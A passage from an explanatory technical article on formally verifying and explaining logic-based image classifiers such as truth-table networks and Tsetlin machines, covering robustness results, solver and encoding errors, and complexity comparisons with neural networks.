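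Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture*, give an example with four input bits and weights of 10, −1, 3 and −5. The filter outputs 1 if the weighted sum is positive. Its 16-row truth table simplifies to

x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃).

If x₀ is 1, the sum is at least 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so the output is always 1. If x₀ is 0, only the weight of 3 can make the sum positive, and the −5 outweighs it when both apply. The formula omits the second input, x₁, because its weight is too small to change the output.

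The later version, from *Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024), reached 70.75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 189 million gates. The medium LogicTreeNet of Petersen and colleagues is slightly more accurate with about 3 million gates. A larger truth-table network reached 84.63 percent with 1.2 billion gates, but its first layer uses decimal weights.

The networks that the 2024 paper verified are much smaller. In its robustness tests, every pixel's brightness can shift by up to a set fraction of the full range. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed shift:

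| Images | Largest shift | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.33 | 95.12 | 0.012 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.43 | 66.24 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.23 | 32.32 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.13 | 21.08 | 0.04 |

No query timed out. The MNIST result for small shifts is impressive and is the best evidence that a solver can handle a useful logic-based image classifier. But the CIFAR-10 network that the solver checks in a fraction of a second misclassifies more than half the images, and these tests do not include the one with 70.75 percent accuracy.

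These times are not comparable with those for the Tsetlin machines. A small brightness shift changes an input bit only if the pixel is already close to a threshold, and few pixels in a digit are, whereas Przybysz and colleagues let the solver flip any pixel from black to white. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the speed-up of about 10,000 times over a leading verifier for ordinary neural networks was also measured on different networks.

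### Errors in the proof itself

A solver's proof applies to the formula that encodes the classifier, and that formula may not match the classifier. In the paper by Przybysz and colleagues, the definition of a Tsetlin machine treats a tied vote as a "no", but the encoding treats it as a "yes". The machine and the formula would therefore give opposite answers for an image whose votes tie.

Solvers can have bugs. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a solver that writes out its proof for a separate program to check, and this work uncovered a bug in the solver. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test of the verifiers on small neural networks with known answers, built from 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable.

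### Why voting makes questions hard

A single clause is easy to analyse. If "a AND c" is true, flipping either input makes it false, and its smallest sufficient reason is both literals together. If the clause is false, any one false literal is a sufficient reason.

Satisfiability for general circuits is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

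Classifiers that vote over many clauses are hard to analyse, like general circuits. A Tsetlin machine can compute any OR of clauses if each clause votes for the class and two added clauses, "a" and "NOT a" for some input bit a, vote against it. Exactly one of the added clauses is true for any image, so there is always one vote against, and the sum is zero or more exactly when at least one of the original clauses is true. Analysing a Tsetlin machine is therefore at least as hard as analysing an OR of clauses.

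Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, studied nine questions about explaining and verifying classifiers. All nine have fast methods for a single decision tree, and none does for an OR of clauses unless P = NP. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved similar results for votes over decision trees. Together with Barceló and colleagues' results for neural networks, they give this comparison:

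| Question about one image | One clause | Vote over many clauses | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k flips change the class? | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do these pixels fix the class? | easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do any k pixels fix the class? | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a coNP-complete question, a counterexample is quick to check, but a proof that none exists may be slow to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder, because even checking a proposed set of pixels means solving a coNP-complete problem. Gate networks belong in the same column as voting clauses because gates can also build any OR of clauses. By this measure, neither family is easier to explain than a neural network.

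Bassan and colleagues found that voting ensembles remain hard to analyse even when every member is tiny, but become easy when they contain only a few decision trees. A clause works like a small decision tree that checks one literal at a time. Keeping only a handful of clauses therefore guarantees easier analysis, but limiting each clause to eight literals does not.

These results all concern the worst case, and a trained model may be much easier to analyse. Truth-table networks, for example, were fast to check, but the timeouts on MNIST show that the difficulty can also occur in practice. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable.

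*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) instead converts a binary digit classifier into a special kind of circuit that makes many such questions quick to answer. The conversion then becomes the hard part, and according to the paper, SAT solving scales better.

### What a proof leaves open

A solver can prove that every image within a given distance of a test image gets the same class as that image, or that a specified fault never occurs. The user has to choose the distance or specify the fault. Shifting a 20-pixel-tall vertical stroke sideways by one pixel flips 40 pixels, so a proof covering up to five flipped pixels does not cover this harmless change.

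A classifier can also be robust because its output barely depends on the image. The four-clause machine resists single-pixel flips around the left column because it outputs "upright" for 14 of the 16 possible images, including a blank one. A classifier that always gave the same output would pass every robustness test. A solver would immediately find the mistake on the blank image, but only if someone thought to check blank images.

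A proof also does not give a gate a meaning. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) learn a formula from examples and then build a neural network that provably computes it, but they do not claim that each neuron has its own meaning. They also leave majority votes out of their formulas, citing evidence that people check statements with "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than statements with "all" or "some".
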